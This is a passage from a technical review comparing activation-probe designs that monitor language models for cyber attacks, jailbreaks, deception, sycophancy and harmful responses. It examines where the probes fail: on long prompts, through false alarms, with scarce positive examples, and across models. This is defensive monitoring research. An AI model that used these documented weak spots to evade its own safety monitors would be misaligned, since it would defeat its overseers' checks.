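When the researchers trained a probe with attention and scored it with MultiMax, it caught every long attack but flagged 70.49% of the harmless multi-turn conversations. Using MultiMax for both training and scoring lowered that rate to 3.28%. During attention training, a token with a low query score can have a high value without affecting the result much. MultiMax does not use the query, so the same token can set the maximum at test time.

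A mismatch between training and scoring could also explain the linear EMA probe's false alarms. That probe was trained with the mean but scored by its peaks, and it flagged a similar share of the same conversations as the attention-trained probe. The attention-trained probe had this problem despite its MLP, so the linear readout may not be the main cause. A linear probe trained on local peaks might raise far fewer false alarms.

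A probe trained with windowed attention can switch to MultiMax without the same damage. Each window has only ten tokens, and training penalises a harmless text if its highest-scoring window scores too high, so fewer misleading tokens go uncorrected.

Adding heads made MultiMax much less reliable. With 20 heads, the version trained and scored with MultiMax flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts and had a total error of 38.14%. Each extra head adds another maximum taken over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Doubling the heads in windowed attention raised the total error only from 2.64% to 2.74%.

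All these probes used the same MLP design, but their total error ranged from 2.50% to 38.14%, so an MLP readout does not guarantee good performance on long texts.

### How much depends on the random seed

Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and reported the test error of the seed with the lowest validation error. They also published the test errors of the median seed and of the seed with the lowest test error, which a developer could identify only by looking at the test results.

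| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, maximum of an EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| MLP, attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MLP, MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| MLP, windowed attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The best attention probe seed had a lower error than the best windowed attention seed. Attention probes were weakest on long texts, so some of the 100 probes had probably learned by chance to handle them. The validation data contained no long texts, so it could not be used to identify those seeds. Windowed attention is therefore better partly because it is more reliable, with a typical seed that does almost as well as its best.

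To account for luck in choosing a seed, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds and selected the best on validation data each time. Windowed attention beat both linear probes in every resample, ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of resamples, and MultiMax in more than 99.9%. Comparisons between the leading designs were close to ties.

These figures reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of test texts. With only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, flagging two more raises the false-alarm rate by more than three percentage points. The drop from 203 missed long attacks to 7 is far too large for this to matter, but small differences in total error are much less certain.

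Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, had a total error of 2.04% and cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe. A system that used a probe and sent only the uncertain cases to Flash had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Training attention on long texts

The ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them. When the researchers added long texts to the training data, it missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts. Its total error fell from 3.53% to 2.38%, slightly below the 2.64% of windowed attention trained on short texts.

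The architecture did not change, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of attention pooling. Training can evidently make the query separate harmful tokens from the rest by a large enough margin. But the activations for the long prompts did not fit in accelerator memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as costly.

The small lead over windowed attention may not be meaningful. The published seed statistics leave out the long-trained probe. Its miss rate of 1.34% also does not match a whole number of misses out of 231 attacks, so the researchers may have measured it on a slightly different set.

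An attention probe isn't the best choice for every task, even when the training texts are long. Alfano and colleagues trained their cyber probes on conversations with a median length of about 18,600 tokens. Their attention probe and the probe that scores each token separately both had an MLP readout, but they read different layers and their MLPs had different widths. The table gives partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5.

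| Probe | Locating harmful chunks | Classifying whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on each token | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| MLP, then attention | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| MLP, then recurrent network | 0.884 | 0.950 |

Attention was clearly worse than the separate token scores at locating harm, though the two differed little on whole conversations. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, the attention probe flagged 16.73% of harmless chunks, compared with 8.74% for the MLP alone. This may be because the running-average formula gives later harmless tokens little weight after a harmful passage with high query scores, so the score can stay high after the harm stops. Windowed attention would drop the passage from its average after ten tokens, but Alfano and colleagues did not test it.

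### An automated search finds similar rules

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the system tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the initial probe's test error and perfect performance.

An early design from the search was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head's maximum. It had a total error of 2.87%. The researchers had given AlphaEvolve an attention probe, not MultiMax, so the search found the hard maximum independently.

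The final design, which reached 2.53%, is more elaborate. For each head it first computes a gated value for every token:

$$g_{h,t} = (p_h \cdot y_t)\,\ln\!\big(1 + e^{r_h \cdot y_t}\big),$$

where $p_h$ and $r_h$ are learned vectors. The logarithm is a smooth version of the ReLU, so the second factor can reduce a token's value almost to zero or amplify it. The probe then combines the highest and lowest values of each head:

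$$S = \sum_h \Big[a_h \max_t g_{h,t} - b_h \min_t g_{h,t}\Big].$$

The learned weights $a_h$ and $b_h$ can be negative, so one token that strongly indicates harmless content can lower the score of a text of any length. In plain MultiMax, adding a token can never lower the score.

The gate multiplies two functions of the same token, so this design changes both the readout and the pooling rule. Its gain over attention therefore cannot be attributed to the minimum, the maximum or the gate alone. Training also penalised large weights and overlapping heads, which could have contributed to the gain.

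AlphaEvolve's search had an advantage over the designs made by hand because it received error rates on some long texts as feedback, although the probes did not train on those texts. Some of its apparent progress was also noise. The researchers believe a large early drop in error came partly from lucky random seeds, and the final designs improved on attention by less in the main test than expected from the search results.

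### The missing combinations

The table arranges the main results by readout and pooling rule, with total error in each cell.

| Readout | Mean | Maximum of an EMA | Attention | MultiMax | Windowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.18% | 8.63% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| MLP | Not reported | Not reported | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% |

The study did not test any pooling rule with both readouts. It can therefore show the effect of changing the pooling rule for each readout, but not how much the MLP contributes or whether the MLP and better pooling produce the same gain.

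A mean-pooled MLP would be the most useful nonlinear probe to add. Kramár and colleagues define one and write in the introduction that MultiMax handles long texts better, but they report no results for the mean-pooled MLP in their tables. It might do well on jailbreaks, since the MLP could select suspicious tokens before averaging. It would probably still miss long attacks at a threshold chosen on short texts, because the mean divides by prompt length.

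The paper does not test a linear probe that uses windowed attention and is trained without the MLP. If this probe matched the full design's 2.64%, the MLP would be unnecessary for this task. If it raised many more false alarms, the MLP would be helping to distinguish attacks from harmless security work. The paper's later revision does not add this probe.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, come closer to the comparison for nonlinear probes. They inserted documents with personal data into texts of up to 2,048 tokens and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect the insertions. A MultiMax probe with ten heads and an MLP of width 100 classified all 100 test texts correctly, while a much larger MLP applied to the averaged activations classified 72% correctly.

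Both probes are nonlinear, so the presence of an MLP cannot by itself explain the gap. But MultiMax read a middle layer, while the other probe read the last layer. MultiMax also applied its MLP before pooling, where it can help select tokens, while the other probe applied its MLP after pooling.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap on another task, detecting whether a user's request contradicts the model's standing instructions. On three Qwen3.5 models, MultiMax classified 91.3% to 93.5% of texts correctly, compared with 77.7% to 81.7% for an MLP that read only the last token. The two probes again read different layers.

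The missing probes for Gemini would take relatively little compute to train. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk, which lets researchers try another readout or pooling rule without rerunning the language model.

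## Attention probes on public text-classification tasks

Attention probes first appeared as a baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether sparse autoencoder features help a classifier on public tasks such as recognising spam, hate speech or front-page headlines. In later tests on similar tasks, the apparent gain from attention depended on the task and on how well researchers trained the simpler probes.

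### A stronger baseline for sparse autoencoders

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 binary classification datasets with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Most of their classifiers used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that performed best on validation data and measured its test AUROC, first excluding methods that used autoencoder features and then including them. Including these methods did not improve test AUROC overall.

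Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder features over raw activations when they max-pooled both. Kantamneni and colleagues, like Tillman and Mossing, doubted that max-pooling suits raw activations, so they repeated the comparison with a better pooling rule for the raw activations, single-head attention with a linear readout.

| Pooling of autoencoder features | Pooling of raw activations | Datasets on which the features won |
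|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

In the middle row, only the autoencoder features could draw on the whole text. More than half of their wins disappeared once the raw activations could too. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a LessWrong post, the researchers write that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

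Attention scored higher than last-token reading on 18 of these 46 datasets, lower on 21 and the same on 7. Its average advantage was 0.006 AUROC, and all of it came from five datasets with gains of 0.037 to 0.092. On the other 41, attention was 0.002 worse on average. Attention still changed the win rates because the researchers could choose it where it helped and use the last token elsewhere.

The table has no mean-pooled probe on raw activations, so it does not show whether learned token weights do better than equal ones. The paper says its table shows that coordinate maxima work poorly on raw activations, but the table has no column for them.

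Kantamneni and colleagues also tested nonlinear readouts without pooling. Using only the last token, they compared logistic regression with four other methods, including MLPs with one to three hidden layers, and tried ten settings for each method. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. With no tokens to select, the MLPs could gain only by combining features nonlinearly, and that rarely made them the best choice. The MLPs had only 16 to 64 units per layer and at most 1,024 training examples, so a larger MLP with more data might do better.

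### The best pooling rule changes with the task

The published results include linear classifiers on the same set of autoencoder features, pooled with each of three fixed rules. The table gives the average AUROC for two groups of datasets. The first group contains the ten datasets from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The second contains three of the datasets on which attention gained most, one on hate speech and two on emotions in tweets.

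| Input and pooling rule | Ten datasets from Gurnee and colleagues | Hate speech and emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, last token | 0.990 | 0.740 |
| Raw activations, attention | 0.977 | 0.813 |
| Autoencoder features, last token | 0.983 | 0.702 |
| Autoencoder features, maximum | 0.958 | 0.796 |
| Autoencoder features, mean | 0.911 | 0.755 |

For both kinds of input, reading the last token worked best on the first group of datasets and worst on the second. It beat attention on all ten datasets in the first group.

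In those ten tasks, a probe must detect a phrase such as "living room" in a text or identify a named person's occupation. If the texts end on or near the phrase or name, the last activation would concentrate the evidence, and pooling could only dilute it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest averages or maxima when a property, such as a document's language, belongs to many tokens and the researcher does not know which of them the model uses to represent it.

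The last token can also correlate with the label because of a quirk in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A last-token probe scored 0.975 on this dataset, probably in part because of this difference.

EleutherAI found a similar split with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Its first group of datasets came from MOSAIC, an earlier project on classifying text with autoencoder features, and included bank customers' queries, news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on this group, but the reverse was generally true on the second group, which came from Gurnee and colleagues.

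Other studies also disagree about which pooling rule works best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for recognising environmental content, while taking each coordinate's maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used small models' activations to predict how informative answers to mathematics problems were. Mean pooling beat the other pooling rules when all were tested with logistic regression, and logistic regression beat the other classifiers when all were tested with mean pooling.

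### One head, two heads and eight

On the MOSAIC datasets, EleutherAI's attention probe mostly beat the mean probe when it had eight heads, but gave mixed results with one. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, where averaging works badly, one head was enough to beat the mean probe. EleutherAI published these results as scatter plots of accuracy, which make it easier to see how often each probe won than by how much.

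Some of the MOSAIC tasks have many classes, which may explain why extra heads helped. One task sorts bank customers' queries into 77 types. Each head in EleutherAI's probe has a separate value vector for every class but only one query vector, so all 77 classes share its token weights. With eight heads, one head can give more weight to words about cards and another to words about exchange rates, which would be a gain from pooling. A probe that only separates harmful from harmless texts has less need for this, though it might use different heads for different kinds of harm.

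Extra heads also make the probe more nonlinear. Under Huben and Morris's construction, two heads can combine features within a token in ways that one head cannot. EleutherAI's comparison does not separate this benefit from the benefit of having more sets of token weights.

### Why attention can lose to the last token

On the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, eight-head attention was not clearly better than a last-token probe, and the results were noisy. This is puzzling, because EleutherAI's probe includes last-token reading as a limiting case. It adds $p \cdot t$ to the query score of token number $t$, where training fits the position weight $p$. If the query scores are otherwise equal, the last token of a long text receives a share of about

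$$1 - e^{-p}$$

of the total weight. The share is 63% for $p = 1$, 95% for $p = 3$ and 99% for $p = 5$. The position weight therefore doesn't have to be anywhere near infinite for the probe to act like a last-token probe.

The limiting case guarantees only that the best attention probe fits the training data at least as well as the best last-token probe, and training may not find that probe. EleutherAI started the query vectors at zero. If the position weight $p$ also starts at zero, every token has equal weight and the probe begins as a mean probe, which does worse than a last-token probe on these datasets. The optimizer, AdamW, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, for example, the 500 training steps could raise $p$ to about 0.5, which gives the last token 39% of the weight. The query vector could increase that share,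 but only if last tokens have distinctive activations.

Even a perfect fit to the training data would not guarantee better results on new texts. On a two-class task, an eight-head attention probe has about 16 times as many weights as a linear probe on the last token, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

*ReLope* (2026) also starts an attention probe with a near-zero query. The probe predicts whether a model that takes text and images will answer correctly, a task for which the last token was the strongest fixed choice. Starting with a large position weight instead would make the probe begin as a last-token probe, which training could then improve. EleutherAI does not report testing this.

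EleutherAI also measured how widely the probes spread their attention. For a text of $T$ tokens with weights $a_t$, it computed the entropy of the weights and compared it with the entropy of equal weights:

$$\frac{-\sum_t a_t \ln a_t}{\ln T}.$$

The ratio is 1 for a mean probe and 0 for a probe that puts all its weight on one token. In a text of 100 tokens, a probe that weights ten tokens equally and ignores the rest has a ratio of 0.5. EleutherAI averaged the ratio over texts and heads. This average varied greatly between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads.

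The extra accuracy of eight-head probes therefore doesn't seem to come from each head concentrating on fewer tokens. On the datasets from Gurnee and colleagues, adding heads moved the average ratio further from 0, the value for reading only the last token. But the average can be high even when the probe relies mostly on one token. If one head attends only to the last token and the other seven weight all tokens equally, the average is 0.875, even if the seven have such small values that they hardly affect the result. The ratio also doesn't show which tokens receive the weight, since it is 0 for a head that attends only to the first token as well.

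### How much the optimizer contributes

EleutherAI got better mean probes with LBFGS than with AdamW. LBFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves and chooses its steps accordingly. It suits linear probes with a fixed pooling rule because their logistic regression loss, unlike an attention probe's loss, is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Eight-head attention beat the mean probe on every dataset when the mean probe was trained with AdamW, but only on most datasets when it was trained with LBFGS. If EleutherAI had used only AdamW, it would have credited attention with a gain that came partly from a poorly fitted baseline. Single-head attention gave mixed results even against the AdamW-trained mean probe.

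LBFGS is not always the better choice. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), LBFGS performed as well as or slightly worse than stochastic gradient descent for linear probes on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task. *Telling FIBS* tuned the optimizer settings separately for each kind of probe, and its linear probe did best with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.005.

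### A linear baseline of 0.814

Kramár and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, a fiftieth of that. Besides their cyber tests, they tried their probes on 12 of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, with activations from Gemma-2 9B. They again used 100 random seeds per design and report these median AUROCs:

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention with an MLP | 0.975 |
| Designs found by AlphaEvolve | 0.975 |
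| Logistic regression, from Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.944 |
| Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe | 0.814 |

These medians come from the text of the paper's appendix. The table there gives 0.983 for attention and 0.951 for logistic regression, but its value for the linear probe, 0.814, is about the same as in the text. The table covers only nine datasets, which may explain the difference.

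Kramár and colleagues' attention probe has an AUROC 0.161 higher than their own linear probe and 0.031 higher than the older logistic regression. Most of the 0.161 gain comes from the weakness of the linear probe, but the 0.031 gain still matters because it removes more than half of the remaining error (1 − AUROC). Kramár and colleagues used training settings meant for much larger probes, and their charts use the older logistic regression as the reference.

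They use the weak linear probe again in another appendix, where they compare the benefit of a better architecture with that of a better random seed. The median AUROC is 0.933 for attention and 0.824 for the linear probe. A better seed adds 0.011 on average, so they conclude that architecture matters about ten times as much. The ratio would be about three if they used attention's gain of 0.031 over logistic regression instead.

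The 0.13 gap between the two linear classifiers could come from pooling as well as poor tuning. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages over all tokens, while Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression used only the last one. Kramár and colleagues copied the last-token scores, as their figures for three of the datasets match the last-token results of 0.833, 0.978 and 0.951 after rounding. The appendix's table of scores for individual datasets shows where the gap arises.

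| Dataset | Linear, mean | Logistic regression, last token | MLP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| News: technology | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News: politics | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| News: entertainment | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Commonsense Morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
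| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The mean probe did about as well as logistic regression on news topics and short descriptions but fell far behind on most of the tasks about ethics and truth. Pooling could produce this pattern. Words throughout an article reveal its topic, so averaging them works well. In the virtue-ethics task, the answer depends on whether a character trait fits a described scenario. The last token comes after both the trait and the scenario, so the model could have compared them by then.

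Undertraining could produce the same pattern, because harder tasks may need weights further from their starting values. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 steps of AdamW can move each weight by only about 0.1, compared with about 5 at the rate *Telling FIBS* used. Training a mean probe with LBFGS on the same activations would show how much of the gap is due to training, and would take very little compute.

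The ranking of the MLP probes also differs from the cyber results, where windowed attention did best because of its advantage on very long prompts. Here ordinary attention had the highest rounded median in the table, 0.983, while MultiMax and ten-head windowed attention both had 0.979. Kramár and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention may be the best choice when the texts a probe is used on resemble its training texts.

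### The jump on Commonsense Morality

On Commonsense Morality, where the task is to classify whether a described action is wrong, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.83. Kantamneni and colleagues' single-head attention probe scored 0.86, and Kramár and colleagues' attention probe scored 0.94.

The first step, from 0.83 to 0.86, involves no MLP. The second step is larger, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that their MLP may explain it. But their probe also has ten heads instead of one and was trained with different settings, and EleutherAI's results show that extra heads can help without an MLP. The two studies may also have split the dataset differently into training and test texts.

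Pooling affects the score even with the MLP in place. Kramár and colleagues' ordinary, MultiMax and windowed attention probes scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on this dataset when they used the same pooling rule for training and scoring. Probes trained with windowed attention but scored with MultiMax reached 0.89 with ten heads and 0.87 with twenty. Changing the pooling moved the score by up to 0.07, nearly as much as the difference the researchers attribute to the MLP.

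The news datasets provide weaker evidence that the MLP helps. On political news, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe scored about 0.98, compared with 0.965 for the older attention probe. However, logistic regression on the last token, which uses neither an MLP nor pooling, had already reached 0.978.

Two more probes on Commonsense Morality would separate the explanations. A ten-head attention probe without the MLP, trained as carefully, would show how much the heads and the training contribute. An MLP on the last token alone would isolate the effect of a nonlinear readout. Kantamneni and colleagues trained such MLPs but did not include them in their table of scores by dataset.

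## Comparisons from 2026 on harmful responses, scarce labels and transfer between models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare pooling rules on safety data, often under conditions that a deployed monitor would face, such as having very few examples of the target behaviour or being tested on texts unlike the training texts. Their results differ on whether learned pooling helps, partly because of unequal training.

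### Two estimators and three pooling rules

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares two ways of fitting a linear readout to activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression fits the weights to the labels. The difference of means needs no iterative training, because its weights are the average activation of texts with the behaviour minus the average activation of texts without it. The table gives AUROC for the five combinations of estimator and pooling rule that the researchers trained, measured on test sets that differ in source or subject from the training texts.

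| Estimator and pooling | Deception: AI Liar | Deception: Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

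Pooling mattered somewhat more than the estimator. Switching between last-token and mean pooling changed the AUROC by 0.074 on average, while switching estimators changed it by 0.052. Pooling still mattered more when AI Liar, which has only 54 texts, was excluded.

The two choices also interact. The switch in pooling changed the AUROC by 0.105 on average with logistic regression and by 0.044 with the difference of means. On all four test sets, logistic regression either gained more from averaging or lost less. On the deception sets, this may be because the researchers cut the last five words from each training answer, while the test answers are complete. The last token of a training answer therefore falls in the middle of a sentence, and logistic regression may have fitted details of those tokens that don't carry over to the test answers.

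Averaging did worst on sycophancy, where the model either agrees with a user's false claim or corrects it. The replies are about a dozen tokens long and follow a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany." Usually only the final word shows whether the model agreed with the user, so averaging dilutes the evidence even in such short replies. Attention can learn to give more weight to that word, and in one example it gave the answer token 38% of the weight. Attention did best of the three logistic-regression probes on this task, but the difference of means on the last token did better.

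With logistic regression, attention pooling beat mean pooling on two test sets and lost on the other two. Its advantage was clearer on held-out texts from the same source as the training data. For high stakes, it caught 94.4% of positive texts at a 1% FPR, compared with 86.2% for mean pooling. On conversations from Anthropic HH-RLHF, attention pooling caught 7.3% and mean pooling 5.1%, but attention pooling had the lower AUROC. The researchers chose each layer using a mean-pooled probe, which may slightly favour mean pooling.

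All five probes have a linear readout, so this grid compares ways of fitting the weights but does not test a nonlinear readout.

### Learning token weights from few positives

An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter from the same labels that teach it how to score them. Let $S$ be the probe's score for a text, $p$ the resulting probability and $y$ the label. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the query is

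$$(p-y)\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t - S)\,x_t .$$

If every token in a text has the same value, $v \cdot x_t$ equals $S$ and that text does not change the query during training. The value vector therefore has to give tokens different values before training can adjust the query to weight some tokens more than others.

Suppose 12 of 600 training texts are harmful and the probe starts by giving every text a probability of 2%. The error $p-y$ is then −0.98 for each harmful text and 0.02 for each harmless one. These errors add up to the same size in each class, so the 12 harmful texts supply half of the training signal. Any other feature that those 12 texts happen to share can distort both the value and the query. A mean probe has equally few harmful examples, but it has no query to learn and its loss is convex.

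McKenzie and colleagues found that attention pooling needed about 100 examples to outperform mean pooling when the classes were balanced. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one positive example. The probes detected spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. Twelve of the 13 probes combined each of three kinds of classifier with each of four pooling methods (last-token, mean, max and softmax), and the other used attention. They trained each probe with either as many negative texts as positive ones or all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

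Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. With 1 to 10 positives, they raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, compared with 0.000 and 0.007 with 50 to 150 positives. The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam in text messages, where the AUROC rose by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but the TPR at 1% FPR fell by 0.031.

On spam emails, the attention probe had a lower AUROC when trained on the imbalanced set, but it often had a high TPR at 1% FPR when trained on the balanced one. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the many negatives overwhelmed it. They show the scores of individual probes only in charts.

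Their training settings may also have disadvantaged the attention probe. They weighted the loss to give both classes equal influence for the linear and sparse autoencoder probes, but mention no such weighting for attention. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, a probe that gives every text a probability of 1/1,751 has an average loss of only 0.0048. They also used early stopping for the attention probe, with a setting of 0.005. If this is the smallest drop in average loss that counts as progress, as is usual, learning to recognise the one positive text would not have lowered the loss enough to keep training going.

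Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a clearer case where attention performed poorly. Six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from ToxicChat and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Each dataset supplied 600 training prompts. Only 2.0% to 12.2% of a model's BeaverTails answers were unsafe, which leaves about 12 to 73 positive training examples per model, compared with about 52 to 68 for ToxicChat.

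The probes in this test did not read the activations directly. Bakker and Louizos wanted probes that work on more than one model, so they described each token by its angles to 600 reference points called anchors:

$$\theta_j(x) = \arccos\frac{x \cdot r_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's activations from all layers, concatenated into one vector, and $r_j$ is the corresponding vector for anchor prompt $j$. Every model processes the same anchor prompts, so the angles form a common set of features even when the models differ in width and depth.

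On these anchored features, single-head attention consistently did worse than a linear probe with mean pooling. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on ToxicChat. The paper calls the gaps large but gives no scores for attention. Bakker and Louizos suggest that training can reach a reasonable loss by concentrating on the many safe answers, which puts little pressure on the pooling weights to find evidence of harm.

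In support of this explanation, giving the two classes equal weight in the loss improved the attention probe substantially but changed the mean probe's AUROC by at most 0.004 when training and testing used the same model. The attention probe still performed worse overall, and stronger regularisation did not close the gap.

Reweighting doesn't add positive examples. For the model with the fewest unsafe answers, a training batch of 64 would contain 1.3 of them on average, and about a quarter of batches would contain none. Training stopped if the loss on 200 validation prompts didn't improve for three passes through the data. Only about four of those prompts would have had unsafe answers, so the stopping point could easily have been due to chance.

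The scarcity of unsafe answers can't be the whole explanation, because attention nearly matched the mean on ordinary activations from the same models with the same number of unsafe answers. The anchored features must have made the problem worse. Bakker and Louizos leave the cause open. Angles to different anchors may be strongly correlated, since a token unlike most anchors has large angles to many of them. This correlation could make it harder for gradient descent to find a useful query.

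Attention pooling came close to mean pooling on short BeaverTails answers but fell well behind on long ones. This suggests that dilution was not the main problem, since dilution would have made attention most helpful on long answers. With little training data, the attention query may be poorly trained and put too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and long texts contain more of them.

### An MLP readout and transfer between models

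Bakker and Louizos also compared a linear readout with an MLP, using mean pooling for both. The MLP had 64 hidden units and acted on the averaged features, as in Oldfield and colleagues' experiment. The table gives AUROC for probes trained and tested on the same model.

| Readout | Ordinary activations: BeaverTails | Ordinary activations: ToxicChat | Anchored features: BeaverTails | Anchored features: ToxicChat |
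|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.965 | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.886 |
| MLP | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.922 | 0.831 |

The MLP did worse than the linear probe in all four comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.055. With 4,096-dimensional activations, its first layer has about 262,000 weights, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen unsafe answers. Oldfield and colleagues had about 86,800 training prompts, and their tuned MLPs were never much worse than the linear probe. The optimizer may also explain part of the gap here, because the MLP used Adam with early stopping and the linear probe appears to have been an ordinary logistic regression.

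The MLP also transferred less well between models than the linear probe. Linear probes on anchored features had an average AUROC of about 0.81 across all pairs of the six models, while MLPs on the same features averaged 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on ToxicChat. Linear probes trained on ordinary activations did not transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same width. Their average AUROC was 0.497, about chance.

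The cause was mostly a difference in the scale of the features. Before applying a probe, the researchers standardised the features using averages and spreads from the model that supplied its training data. When they used the new model's anchor prompts for this step instead, the MLP's AUROC rose to 0.765 and 0.780, while the linear probe's changed by only about 0.01. Suppose a change of model shifts every text's features by the same vector $c$. A linear score becomes

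$$w \cdot (x+c) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot c,$$

so every text gets the same extra amount and the ranking stays the same. In an MLP, the same shift can push hidden units above or below zero, which changes how the remaining features count.

### Four linear rules on harmful responses

Guan and colleagues used far more training data, with 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They fitted linear readouts with four pooling rules to activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, then tested these probes on 829 of the model's own responses to jailbreaks, of which 346 were harmful. They also tested the probes on text from two smaller models, running that text through the 32B model to obtain activations. The text from Qwen3-4B included the model's written reasoning. The table gives AUROC on complete responses.

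| Pooling rule | Passes through the training data | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last token | 200 | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Max of rolling means, 16 tokens | 1 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |

The mean and last-token probes were trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, while the attention and max-of-rolling-means probes had a single pass at 0.001. Undertraining could explain why attention did worse than the mean on the 32B model's responses. Comparing attention with the max of rolling means is fairer because their settings match. Attention had the lower AUROC on all three models' text, by 0.006 to 0.165. In this study, learning the token weights was less useful than taking the highest average over a short window.

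The window rule also did best when the probes scored responses as they unfolded. On the 32B model's text, it caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 3 of 172 safe ones. The mean caught 90.8% but flagged 14 safe responses, and attention caught 82.4% and flagged 8. The exact rates are uncertain because the thresholds were set using only 28 safe responses.

Mean pooling did very poorly on text from other models. It caught only 2.4% of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B as they unfolded, compared with 76.9% for the window rule and 70.1% for attention. A difference in style or length can affect nearly every token and so shift the average. The window rule's peak over 16 tokens may be less sensitive to such differences, as long as the harmful passage still stands out.

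### Selecting tokens and layers together

Learned pooling did much better in a study that also let the probe choose among layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combined the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combined the layers' vectors and applied a linear classifier. They used the same kind of rule for both steps and compared three:

- Direct pooling takes the mean or the largest value of each coordinate.
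- A scoring gate computes $\tanh(w \cdot x_i)$ for each token or layer, then turns these scores into weights with a softmax.
- Multi-head self-attention lets the tokens, and then the layers, exchange information before direct pooling combines them.

The table gives F1 in percent. In the last column, the probe trained on WildGuardMix and the test prompts came from ToxicChat.

| Rule | Added parameters | ToxicChat: Llama-3.2-3B | ToxicChat: gpt-oss-20b | ToxicChat: Qwen3-30B | WildGuardMix: Llama-3.2-3B | Transfer: Llama-3.2-3B |
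|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
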